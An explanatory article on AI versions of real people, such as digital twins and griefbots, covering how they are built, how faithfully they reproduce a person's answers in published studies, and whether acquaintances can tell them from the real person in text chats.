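# AI versions of real people: whether users can tell them from the person, and what follows for identity, trust and consent

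## What is an AI version of a real person?

An AI version of a real person is an AI system built to speak, write, look or answer like a particular person, living or dead, referred to here as the original. Engineers, philosophers and journalists also call these systems digital duplicates, digital twins, clones or replicas. Most of those that converse run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible new text. An amateur can make a crude version by giving a commercial chatbot some of the original's messages.

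Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent a year travelling for work, made a chatbot version of herself for her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she uploaded screenshots of their texts, along with documents setting out her values and the family rules, and encouraged him to ask the chatbot for advice. When he asked how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago, its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." The chatbot referred to Baldeo in the third person, and her son knew what he was using. Although nobody in the family mistook it for her, Baldeo saw its reasoning as her own, telling *Business Insider* that her instinctive reaction was "I was manipulated by my own reasoning".

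### What counts, and what does not

In 2024, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed defining digital duplicates as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people" (quoted in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, 2025). They were trying to work out when copying a person is permissible.

An AI version of a real person imitates a specific individual. Siri and ChatGPT draw on the writing of millions of people and imitate no one in particular. A company can also give a chatbot an invented persona, with a name, a home town and a bad temper, but that persona has no real person's opinions to misrepresent. An AI version can always misrepresent the person it imitates, and most of the difficulties about trust and consent arise from this.

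AI versions are only partial recreations of a person. Some imitate what the person would say or decide, some imitate how the person looks or sounds, and some do both. Baldeo's chatbot had her values and house rules but not her face or voice. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, and it has none of that person's opinions. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues) includes versions of living, recently deceased and historical people. A version of a dead person, used by people who knew them, is usually called a griefbot. It also matters who builds the version, because Baldeo copied herself, while relatives, fans and companies copy other people, sometimes without asking.

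The narrower term "cognitive digital twin" has come into use for systems that model how someone thinks. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) defines such a twin as a computational representation of a specific person's cognitive states, dispositions or processes that is kept up to date with new data. Under this definition, the twin may predict what the person would think, or may act as their proxy. The paper also describes the twin as "a representation of a person, not the person", so the word "twin" does not imply that the system is the person.

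The term "semi-autonomous" takes the most care to apply. It requires the system to produce new words or actions without a human deciding on each one, which a recording does not do. Fortune (2024) described an AI voice that a dying man named Bommer was training on German phrases and sentences, and which cost $15,000 to set up. The voice could answer questions and tell stories about his life without replaying answers he had already given, so it could also say things he never said.

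A ghostwriter fails the same requirement for another reason, because the client reads, changes and signs the draft, and signing it makes the words the client's own. Software that drafts text can come to meet the requirement with little change. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) recounts how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, went from using a bot to draft his prose to letting it talk to his staff directly.

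Some famous "AI clones" turn out to say only what other people have chosen. A family in the Chinese province of Shandong hired a technician, Zhang Zewei, to keep an elderly woman from learning that her only son had died in a car accident. Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, describes an AI creation that can chat with her. But according to CGTN (2026), which draws on a video Zhang posted, Zhang acted out the call and laid the dead man's face and voice over his own. If that is right, Zhang chose the words and the technology changed only how he looked and sounded. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* gives the recreated Princess Leia in *Rogue One* as an example of a digital duplicate, but she seems a doubtful example because film-makers fixed her every line and gesture in advance. Such cases are still relevant to whether people can recognise a false face or voice,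 but not to whether a machine can work out what the real person would have said.

### Three meanings of "blurring the distinction"

People who fear that AI versions blur the line between person and copy may have quite different things in mind:

- Someone gets the source wrong. They take a message, a voice or a face to be the original's when the AI version produced it, or the other way round. A decision about which of the two it came from is a source judgement.
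- Someone knows that the AI version produced the words and treats them as the original's anyway. They thank the original for the kindness, resent her for the insult, or count the advice as hers. This movement of beliefs, feelings, credit or blame between the two is carry-over.
- Someone believes that the AI version is, in some sense, the person.

The woman in Shandong got the source wrong. CGTN reports that she asked the figure on the screen when he would come home. Baldeo's reaction was carry-over from the chatbot to herself. CGTN also describes an AI-generated video that could lead viewers to believe that the copy is the person. In it, the likeness of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor who died in 2016, said that he was "not really gone". His father demanded the video's removal. A viewer who accepted the claim would hold a belief about what Qiao now is, and philosophers would ask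 whether the viewer meant that the figure was Qiao himself (numerical identity) or only very like him (qualitative identity).

Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Teenagers in an experiment might sort their mothers' messages from a chatbot's without a single error. Baldeo's son could presumably have done that too, and it would have made no difference to what happened in his family. If a chatbot imitating Anna fooled everyone, her friends would wrongly believe that she had typed its messages, but that does not involve believing that a program is Anna. A widow who feels that a griefbot carries on her husband's life may know exactly which messages he sent before he died and which the software has sent since.

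The same goes for remedies. Disclosure lets users know they are dealing with an AI version, so it corrects a mistaken source judgement almost by definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also weakens carry-over or the belief that the person lives on in the machine.

### From "is this a human?" to "is this the human I know?"

Most research on telling people from machines derives from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Researchers later settled on a simpler form in which the interrogator questions a human and a machine that both try to seem human.

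Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the three-party test with 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. An interrogator messaged two witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time.

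GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had both received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they were given only some background facts and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention, won 23% of its games. These games lasted only five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, which won 59% of 150 games with the same persona.

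The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and probed for opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, which explains how a machine can beat humans at it.

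The slang-using introvert, however, was not a real person, and the interrogators had never met either witness, so they could not notice when a reply was out of character for someone they knew. Shared background may help interrogators identify the AI. GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games against undergraduates, who could ask one another about lunch spots on campus, and 76% against Prolific participants. The gap was wider for LLaMa, which won 45% and 65%. This evidence is weak because the undergraduates were also younger and asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and in most games they still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

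In the personal test, the judge is someone who knows the original, rather than a stranger, and must pick out that one person. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a theoretical paper, treats likeness to humans in general and fidelity to a target person as logically independent. An invented persona can pass for human without resembling any real person, while a faithful copy of a man who writes stiff, flawless paragraphs might seem like a machine to every stranger even though his sister would recognize him without doubt.

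*Individual Turing Test* (2026) offers a little direct evidence. Seven acquaintances of one person and five strangers chose among that person's real replies and machine-written ones. The strangers chose some of the machine's replies at least as often as the real ones, while the acquaintances chose the real ones most often. With twelve judges and one original, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it is what Brunet's distinction would lead one to expect. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that a machine can sound like a person, but not whether it can sound like a particular person to someone who knows them.

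### Reading the numbers

The pass rate is the share of trials in which judges mistake the AI version for the real person. Jones and Bergen, whose machines did not imitate a particular person, report the share of trials in which judges mistake the machine for a human, and call it a win rate. A pass rate means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would give. This is 50% with two options and 20% with five.

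A success rate also needs a confidence interval, because percentages from small experiments can vary widely by chance. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Before testing any machine, Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play a personal version of Turing's game, with one friend impersonating another and the third guessing. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, with an interval from 39% to 73%. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate below chance, but also with one of nearly three in four. The reported p-value of 0.58 means that guessers flipping coins would land at least this far from 15 out of 30 in 58% of such experiments. GPT-4.5's 73% comes from 185 wins in 254 games, and the same method gives it a narrower interval of about 67% to 78%.

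A result "not distinguishable from chance" can mean that judges cannot tell the two apart, or that the researchers ran too few trials to find out. Jones and Bergen guarded against the second possibility by including ELIZA, an old chatbot. Their interrogators reliably identified it as a machine, so the test could expose a poor imitation.

The way the question is asked also affects the results. In a forced choice, the judge sees both candidates and must pick one. When judges see one message at a time and answer yes or no, they can favour one answer whatever the message, and this bias can be mistaken for a real result.

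Suppose Ben reads 20 messages, ten from his friend Anna and ten from her AI version, and says "Anna" to all of them. The AI version's pass rate is 100%, but only because Ben would say "Anna" whatever he read. He is right about ten of the 20 messages, which is the chance level. Clara reads the same messages and says "Anna" to eight of Anna's and three of the AI version's, so she is right about 15.

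Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d-prime") separates Clara's skill from Ben's habit. It compares H, how often the judge says "human" (or here "Anna") when that is true, with F, how often the judge says it of the machine.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. Clara's d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. Ben's rates are both 100%, which has no finite z-score, so analysts first lower them slightly, say to 95%. His d′ is then 1.64 − 1.64 = 0. A d′ of 0 means the judge's answers show no ability to tell the two apart, however often the judge says "human".

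A judge can also be reliably wrong. Brunet counts such a judge as discriminating, and for choices between two options defines the judge's advantage as |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.46. By this measure they did tell the model from the humans, but they usually mislabelled which was which. Jones and Bergen consider this objection and reply that real people differ in the same way, since one of two human witnesses may well seem more human than the other. That reply is reasonable for a test about people in general, but it does not carry over to a test about Anna. If her friends chose the copy over her 73% of the time, they would have detected a consistent difference between the two, and the copy would be closer to a caricature than to a replica.

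## How closely does an AI version match what the person would say?

A friend may mistake a chatbot's message for Anna's because of its spelling and jokes, even if Anna wouldn't have said the same thing. Researchers use the term "fidelity" for how closely an AI version's answers match what the person would say. They can measure it without judges by asking the person and the AI version the same questions and comparing the answers.

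Published figures appear to differ widely. In one well-known study, AI versions matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. In another, the correlation between the AI versions' answers and the people's was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Both figures are sound, and they differ partly because the systems were given different information and partly because the studies calculated the match differently.

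### From a person's records to a reply

To make an AI version that converses, the builder usually starts with a general language model and adds material about the person. Private messages show how the person writes to friends, and whatever opinions came up. Interviews and questionnaires collect opinions directly, though people may try to make a good impression when they answer. Speeches and published writing are polished and mostly cover the person's public role.

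The simplest way to use this material is to paste it into the prompt (the text the model processes before answering) with an instruction to reply as this person. A two-hour interview fits easily, but ten years of messages may not. For a large archive, retrieval searches for a few passages relevant to each question and adds only those to the prompt. A memory system condenses the records into notes about the person and adds the notes instead. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own texts, so that their habits of phrasing become part of the model itself.

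*Individual Turing Test* used an archive of 72,652 private messages from one volunteer. One question put to its systems was whether the volunteer felt more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or to the slower life of smaller ones. In the retrieval system, software converts the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares this with similar lists for the stored messages, and adds up to five of the closest matches to the prompt along with the question. The model then produces the reply one fragment at a time, choosing partly at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. The fine-tuned system received the question without any retrieved messages, because the researchers had already adjusted a small part of the model on the volunteer's old conversations.

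The volunteer's real answer was big cities, because of the people one meets there. The fine-tuned model replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?" This sounds like a text message but gives no opinion. Retrieval alone produced a longer reply that expressed envy of the opportunities in big cities and worry about the competition, and twice asked the same question back. The two methods together gave "Probably the opportunities. Big cities just offer more possibilities." In this example, fine-tuning supplied most of the style and retrieval most of the substance. The volunteer's acquaintances ranked the replies in line with the same pattern.

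The records used to build an AI version of someone often don't contain the answer to a question it is asked. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built AI versions of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews, and later examined where correct survey answers could have come from. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, the model could infer the answer from something the participant had said. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely on what similar people usually say.

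This may be why extra material of the same sort adds so little. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In *Individual Turing Test*, adding older messages brought the wording of replies closer to the volunteer's, but only up to about eight years of history.

The kind of material matters more than the amount. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might infer more from the same posts. But people seldom write on Facebook about whether they tend to be disorganised,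 whereas an interviewer can ask them directly.

### Fidelity and persuasiveness

A system is persuasive if other people believe that its words came from the person it represents. Sarah Baldeo's chatbot referred to her in the third person, so it could not have passed for her, but it may have been right about what she would allow her son to do. The AI versions in Park's study mostly picked options on questionnaires. As Brunet points out, the 85% figure measures how well recorded answers correspond, not whether the system would convince a judge in conversation.

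A reply can also sound like the person without being what they would say. Suppose Anna gave up meat last year, and someone fine-tunes a model on her messages from before then. A friend suggests a steakhouse, and the model replies "omg yes, 8?" in her usual lower case. The friend is convinced and books a table, but Anna would never have sent that reply. Tests with human judges can miss this failure, because judges can check a reply only against what they already know about the person. The strangers in *Individual Turing Test* who preferred machine-written replies to real ones had only a basic profile of the person.

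### What 85% means

After the interview, Park's participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of it again except the interview. The AI versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the full transcript in the prompt, and chose the same survey answer as the original 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

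normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing makes sense because if Ben answers the same question differently on two days, no system can match him on both. But the result is easy to misread as "right 85% of the time", and it doesn't show how well a system could do with no information about Ben.

This second problem is clearer in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and preferences, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. They put most of each person's answers into a prompt as plain text to create a "digital twin", but held back 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgement, for the twins to complete. The twins scored 71.72% for matching the people's original answers, and the people themselves scored 81.72% when retested, a ratio of 88%.

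Random answers scored 59.17%, which is 72% of the retest score of 81.72%. A twin that used no information about the person could therefore be described as 72% as accurate as the person. The twins scored 71.72%, or 12.55 points above random answers, which is 56% of the 22.55-point gap between random answers and the retest.

Random answers do so well because the measure gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Park's survey measure gives no credit for near misses, so guessing does worse there. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone is a harder baseline to beat. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, this was right 59.3% of the time. Using the interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, about halfway to the 79.5% rate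 at which people matched their own answers when asked again.

The revision also checked whether the interviewer had already asked some of the survey's questions, which could have inflated the original result. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey items that were too similar to interview questions. On the rest, the GPT-4o versions scored 65.6%, or 0.83 after normalisation, so overlap explains little of the headline result. Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so tests by other groups are now more valuable.

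### Why another study found 0.20

In the largest such test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, invited the people behind the twins back for 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The topics ranged from sharing news articles to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. The team preregistered the studies, fixing the 164 outcomes in advance. On average, the twins scored 74.8% for matching their person's answers, with partial credit for near misses. Twins made from only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, scored 74.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full twins' score. The same model with no personal information scored 73.4%.

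The table lists these accuracy figures beside those from the other two studies. Only scores in the same column can be compared, because the questions and scoring differ between columns.

| Where the answers came from | Toubia and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 62.9% | 35.2% |
| The sample's commonest answer | – | – | 59.3% |
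| Model without personal data | – | 73.4% | – |
| Model with demographics only | – | 74.6% | 60.4% |
| Model with the fullest personal data | 71.7% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| The same people, retested | 81.7% | – | 79.5% |

Correlation measures whether people who score high on a question have twins who also score high on it. Personal data did improve correlation, which averaged 0.197 for the full twins, against 0.145 with demographics only and 0.080 with no personal data. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, so each is one point off. Full twins answer 3 and 5, so each is still one point off, but the person with the higher rating now has the twin with the higher rating.

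Even so, 0.197 is low, roughly the correlation between height and intelligence. Park and colleagues had reported 0.77 or 0.78 for personality, but they calculated their correlation for each person, across that person's five traits. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, one outcome at a time. The choice matters a great deal because most people's profiles have a similar shape. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, the average score was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism, so a system that gave everyone the average profile would already correlate with most individuals' profiles.

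Park's supplementary tables allow a comparison of the two calculations on the same AI versions. For the GPT-4o versions built from interviews, the personality correlation was 0.77 within each person. Across people, it ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.68 for neuroticism. In the economic games, the correlation fell from 0.51 within each person to between 0.03 and 0.12 across people. The AI versions predicted fairly well how Anna would play, much of which she shares with everyone else, but they barely predicted whether she would give away more than Ben.

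The figures that show a weaker match are more relevant to an AI version of a particular person such as Anna, because her friends can already guess what a woman of her age and politics would probably say.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. Insufficient individuation matters most for copying a person, and Wellyanto and colleagues describe it as matching a population but not the individual. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* with a set of machine-written answers that reproduces a survey's results perfectly. If the answers are shuffled at random among the people surveyed, the averages stay the same, but hardly anyone still has an answer made for them. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Toubia's twins, they found that twins could reproduce an average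 effect and still give little information about which individuals departed from it.

In Peng's data, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.252 between a twin and the person it imitated, and 0.175 between the twin and the same model without any personal data. So even with hundreds of a person's answers in its prompt, a twin on average answered more like a generic chatbot than like that person. The twins' average answer also differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the outcomes.

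Where the twins' answers differed from the generic answer, they moved towards a stereotype. They were closest of all, at 0.132, to the answers of twins built from demographics alone. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate political views, a problem Peng and colleagues call representation bias. AI versions are therefore likeliest to misrepresent people in these groups.

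The remaining two distortions push everyone's answers in the same direction. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' ideological bias as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology". The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their originals' answers did. Political answers could be further off. About 45% of Toubia's participants supported increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it.

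The twins were hyper-rational, meaning they were better informed and more consistent than the people they imitated. When asked to estimate how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of Toubia's twins gave the correct figure, 54. Another question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. Twins do sometimes reproduce human irrationality. Peng's twins strongly tended to stick with the default option in a famous experiment but showed no such tendency in a newly designed one, probably because the famous result was in the model's training data. An AI version of a stubborn, badly informed person is therefore likely to be reasonable and well informed.

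### Have newer models improved fidelity?

Newer models match people's survey answers modestly better than older ones. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to build AI versions of the same people, and the newer model was more accurate by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, whatever information it was given. The accuracy of AI versions built from both interviews and survey answers rose from 68.3% to 72.8%, but that of versions built from demographics alone rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. The newer model was therefore better at predicting Americans in general, but hardly any better at using what a particular American had told it. Some of the gain also came from giving more consistent answers. Once the researchers corrected for answers that change from one run to the next, the two models' survey scores no longer differed.

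Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, still came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. The data may be part of the problem. A conventional statistical model with the same personal information stayed below 0.29, even though it was trained on up to 650 participants' real answers to the question being predicted. If 500 questionnaire answers contain little evidence about how someone will react to a new situation, a better language model cannot extract much more.

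Park and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2026 when they applied Peng's tests to their Opus 5.5 versions. With interviews and surveys in the prompt, insufficient individuation reversed: the AI versions agreed with the original person 73% of the time and with a generic version, given no information about the person, 64% of the time. With demographics alone, they still agreed more often with the generic version (75%) than with the person (61%). The richer material also cut most of the statistical distortions by about half. It did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games, where none of the AI versions predicted people's choices better than the sample average would have.

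Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) studied 500 members of a German household panel using three freely downloadable models. Like Peng and colleagues, they measured correlation across people, and their best system reached 0.590, three times Peng's figure. That system used the models' reasoning mode and each person's raw answers. Raw answers gave more accurate results than a written summary of the person.

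The models were newer than GPT-4.1, but the questions probably explain more of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann held back 183 questions from the same panel survey that supplied the personal data, which covered work, family, household equipment and time use. A system with hundreds of a person's answers on these subjects has a good basis for predicting another. Park's survey-based versions had a similar advantage on the General Social Survey. Peng's participants faced new situations that nothing in their records closely resembled, as happens when a daughter asks a griefbot whether her father would have liked the man she is about to marry.

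## Can people who know someone tell them from the AI in a text chat?

Testing whether a friend would notice an AI version of someone in conversation requires judges who know that person. Three experiments have used such judges, and the friends did worse than they would probably have expected.

Readers can sometimes recognise people by their writing alone, but it is hard even when everyone involved is human. *Recognizability of Individual Creative Style Within and Across Domains* (2010) reports that eight creative writing students matched passages to the classmates who wrote them 27% of the time, when guessing would have given 14%. They did better with famous writers, matching 34% of passages when guessing would have given 10%. A follow-up with four groups of students, *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (2013), also found that students recognised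 classmates' unfamiliar writing more often than chance.

### Three-minute chats with an acquaintance

The largest of the three experiments, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), had 114 judges and 12 originals. Each judge already knew the original, and the judges ranged from slight acquaintances to close family. Each judge chatted for three minutes with one partner, who was either the original or an AI version. The judge then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), gave reasons, and learned the answer before the next chat. The AI versions replied at about the original's typing speed, with random pauses, so that timing would not give them away.

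Each conversation started with an on-screen prompt. Some prompts, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required no knowledge of the real person's life. Others were about a favourite holiday or a reason for switching degrees.

Three of the systems used commercial models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their prompts contained an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from one of the original's chats. The other systems used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. The researchers fine-tuned it on the original's messages for less than $5. All but one of the systems in the table below also had a memory containing notes on the original's old conversations, grouped under broader headings.

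| Partner in the chat | Pass rate | Accuracy on an even mix | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 83% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 79% | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% | 73% | 1.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 68% | 0.92 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42.1% | 64% | 0.74 |
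| Llama, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 44.4% | 63% | 0.68 |
| The original | 70.5% | – | – |

The last two columns follow from the pass rates. Suppose a judge has 100 chats with originals and 100 with the best AI versions. She correctly accepts about 70.5 of the originals and correctly rejects 100 − 44.4 = 55.6 of the AI versions, so she is right in about 126 of 200 chats, or 63%. Her discriminability is

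d′ = z(0.705) − z(0.444) = 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68

which is about half that of Clara, who was right about 15 of her 20 messages.

Judges mistook a person they knew for a machine in nearly three out of ten chats with real people (the last number in the table). Only 285 of the roughly 1,000 chats were with real people, and judges learned the answer after each one, so they may have come to expect machines. That would lower every pass rate, including the real people's, but should leave d′ roughly unchanged.

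The best system's pass rate comes from 108 chats, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 54%. For the real people, the interval is 65% to 76%. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, so the judges as a group could tell the difference, though not well. The gap between the two best systems could easily be due to chance, and the memory may not have improved the pass rate at all. It did seem to help on personal topics, where average ratings rose from 3.50 to 4.17, and to hurt on impersonal ones, where they fell from 3.48 to 3.19 and the system sometimes forced in irrelevant remembered details.

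### Friends and strangers ranking the same replies

In *Individual Turing Test* (March 2026), judges read a question and six replies, then ranked the replies by how likely each was to be from the volunteer whose private messages supplied the data. One reply was the volunteer's, and the other five came from different systems. The judges did not exchange messages with anyone. Half of the 60 questions were small talk and half asked for opinions. A judge who guessed would have put the real reply first one time in six. All the systems used Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from 2024.

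The seven acquaintances put the real replies first most often and ranked them significantly above the best system's (p = 0.006). All seven had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The five strangers significantly preferred one system's replies to the real ones.

That system combined a memory with a model the researchers had not fine-tuned. Systems of this kind came last when acquaintances were the judges. Their answers were full and considerate, which may be what a stranger expects from a person with a certain job and degree. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer simply preferred big ones, while the memory system said it leaned towards big cities for their opportunities but sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy a small town.

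Acquaintances ranked a fine-tuned system above one that used retrieval alone 61% of the time. They ranked a system that combined both methods above fine-tuning alone 61% of the time and above retrieval alone 69% of the time. Fine-tuning helped most with small talk and retrieval or memory helped most with opinions, and the way the methods work suggests why. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the volunteer's next words across thousands of messages. Short replies and informal phrasing appear often in those messages, so training reinforces them. A view about city life may come up only twice in ten years, too rarely to affect the model much, but retrieval needs to find it only once. The retrieved passage then supplies the opinion without changing the model's style.

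The p-values were calculated as if the rankings were independent, but the same 12 judges produced them all, so the evidence for a difference between friends and strangers is weaker than the p-values indicate. A different volunteer, with more unusual opinions or a plainer style, might also have been harder or easier to copy.

### One man, his friends and his imitators

Wellyanto and colleagues call their personal version of Turing's three-player test the Personal Imitation Game. In the all-human rounds, ten groups of three friends had ten minutes to plan the rescue of a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, or to deal with a runaway train or a bomb in a museum. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would immediately give away the answer. The winners of each round shared $10. The judges were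 right in 17 of the 30 all-human rounds.

The researchers then built an AI version of their lead author, a 29-year-old man, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved 50 excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages, most of which his correspondents had written.

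Twenty of the man's friends, who had known him for between two and 13 years, came to play in pairs. Nobody told them that an AI was taking part. In the first round, one friend imitated the man while the AI version played him, and the other friend had to say which of the two was really him. The friend chose the AI version in 7 of 10 rounds. In the third round, each friend faced the AI version and the man himself, and chose the man in 13 of 20 rounds. (The second round was an all-human game that the researchers included to keep up the pretence.)

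The first of these results does not show that the AI version could pass for the real man. He was not in those rounds, so the judge had to choose between two imitations. An AI version could win every such round and still lose whenever the real man took part.

### What 13 out of 20 can show

Like the all-human result, neither of these is distinguishable from chance. The AI version won 7 of 10 rounds against a human imitator (p = 0.34), and the friends recognised the man in 13 of 20 (p = 0.26). To reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the AI version would have needed to win 9 rounds, and the friends would have needed to recognise the man in 15.

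The friends may still have been doing better than guessing. If they could recognise him 70% of the time, a 20-round experiment would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 42% of the time, so it would miss this ability more often than it would detect it. The researchers would have needed about 90 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 65%.

The 95% interval for 13 of 20 is 43% to 82%, so these friends probably could not have recognised the man nine times out of ten. For 7 of 10, the interval is 40% to 89%, so the AI version may have been somewhat worse at imitating him than his friends were, or far better.

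IMPersona gives some reason to think that the 65% reflects a real, modest ability. In signal detection theory, a judge with a d′ of 0.68 who sees both candidates and must pick one should be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. That comes to about 68%. The two experiments used different systems, originals and chat lengths, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both results are consistent with a true rate somewhat above one half.

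Researchers can also decide in advance to count a result near chance as a pass. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland played 36 games of the general Turing test. Their final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which met the preregistered criterion for the model to pass. Leaving out the undecided games, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%, so they may have had some ability to tell the model from a human. The model also only had to seem human in Finnish, not resemble a particular person.

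The order of the rounds in the Personal Imitation Game would have been a problem even with a larger sample. The AI version always impersonated the man in the first round and always competed against him in the third. By then, every friend had read about ten minutes of its messages, and half had spent a round imitating the man themselves. The man also had to answer two chats at once in the third round, while a separate copy of the AI version handled each chat. It is therefore unclear how much of the AI version's fall from 70% to 35% came from the real man's presence.

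### Clues, and how the AI gave itself away

After the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players and sorted the clues they mentioned into 12 kinds. Most groups relied on four kinds, which were choice of words, habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and signs of sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences, which suggests that friends may not notice when an AI version gets someone's opinions wrong. The topic may have affected this, because the players discussed how to get an elephant off a roof, and few people have settled views on that.

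An AI version can copy most of these clues, but friends who caught this one often did so because it overused or misplaced them. One friend complained of "the overuse of emojis", and another counted three messages that opened with "Yo bruh" in the same format. A third noticed that the man tends to write "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, while the AI version used it far too early. The system had learned which phrases he uses but not when he uses them. Retrieval may encourage this kind of error, because a model given 50 excerpts of a man's messages can easily treat everything distinctive in them as something to include.

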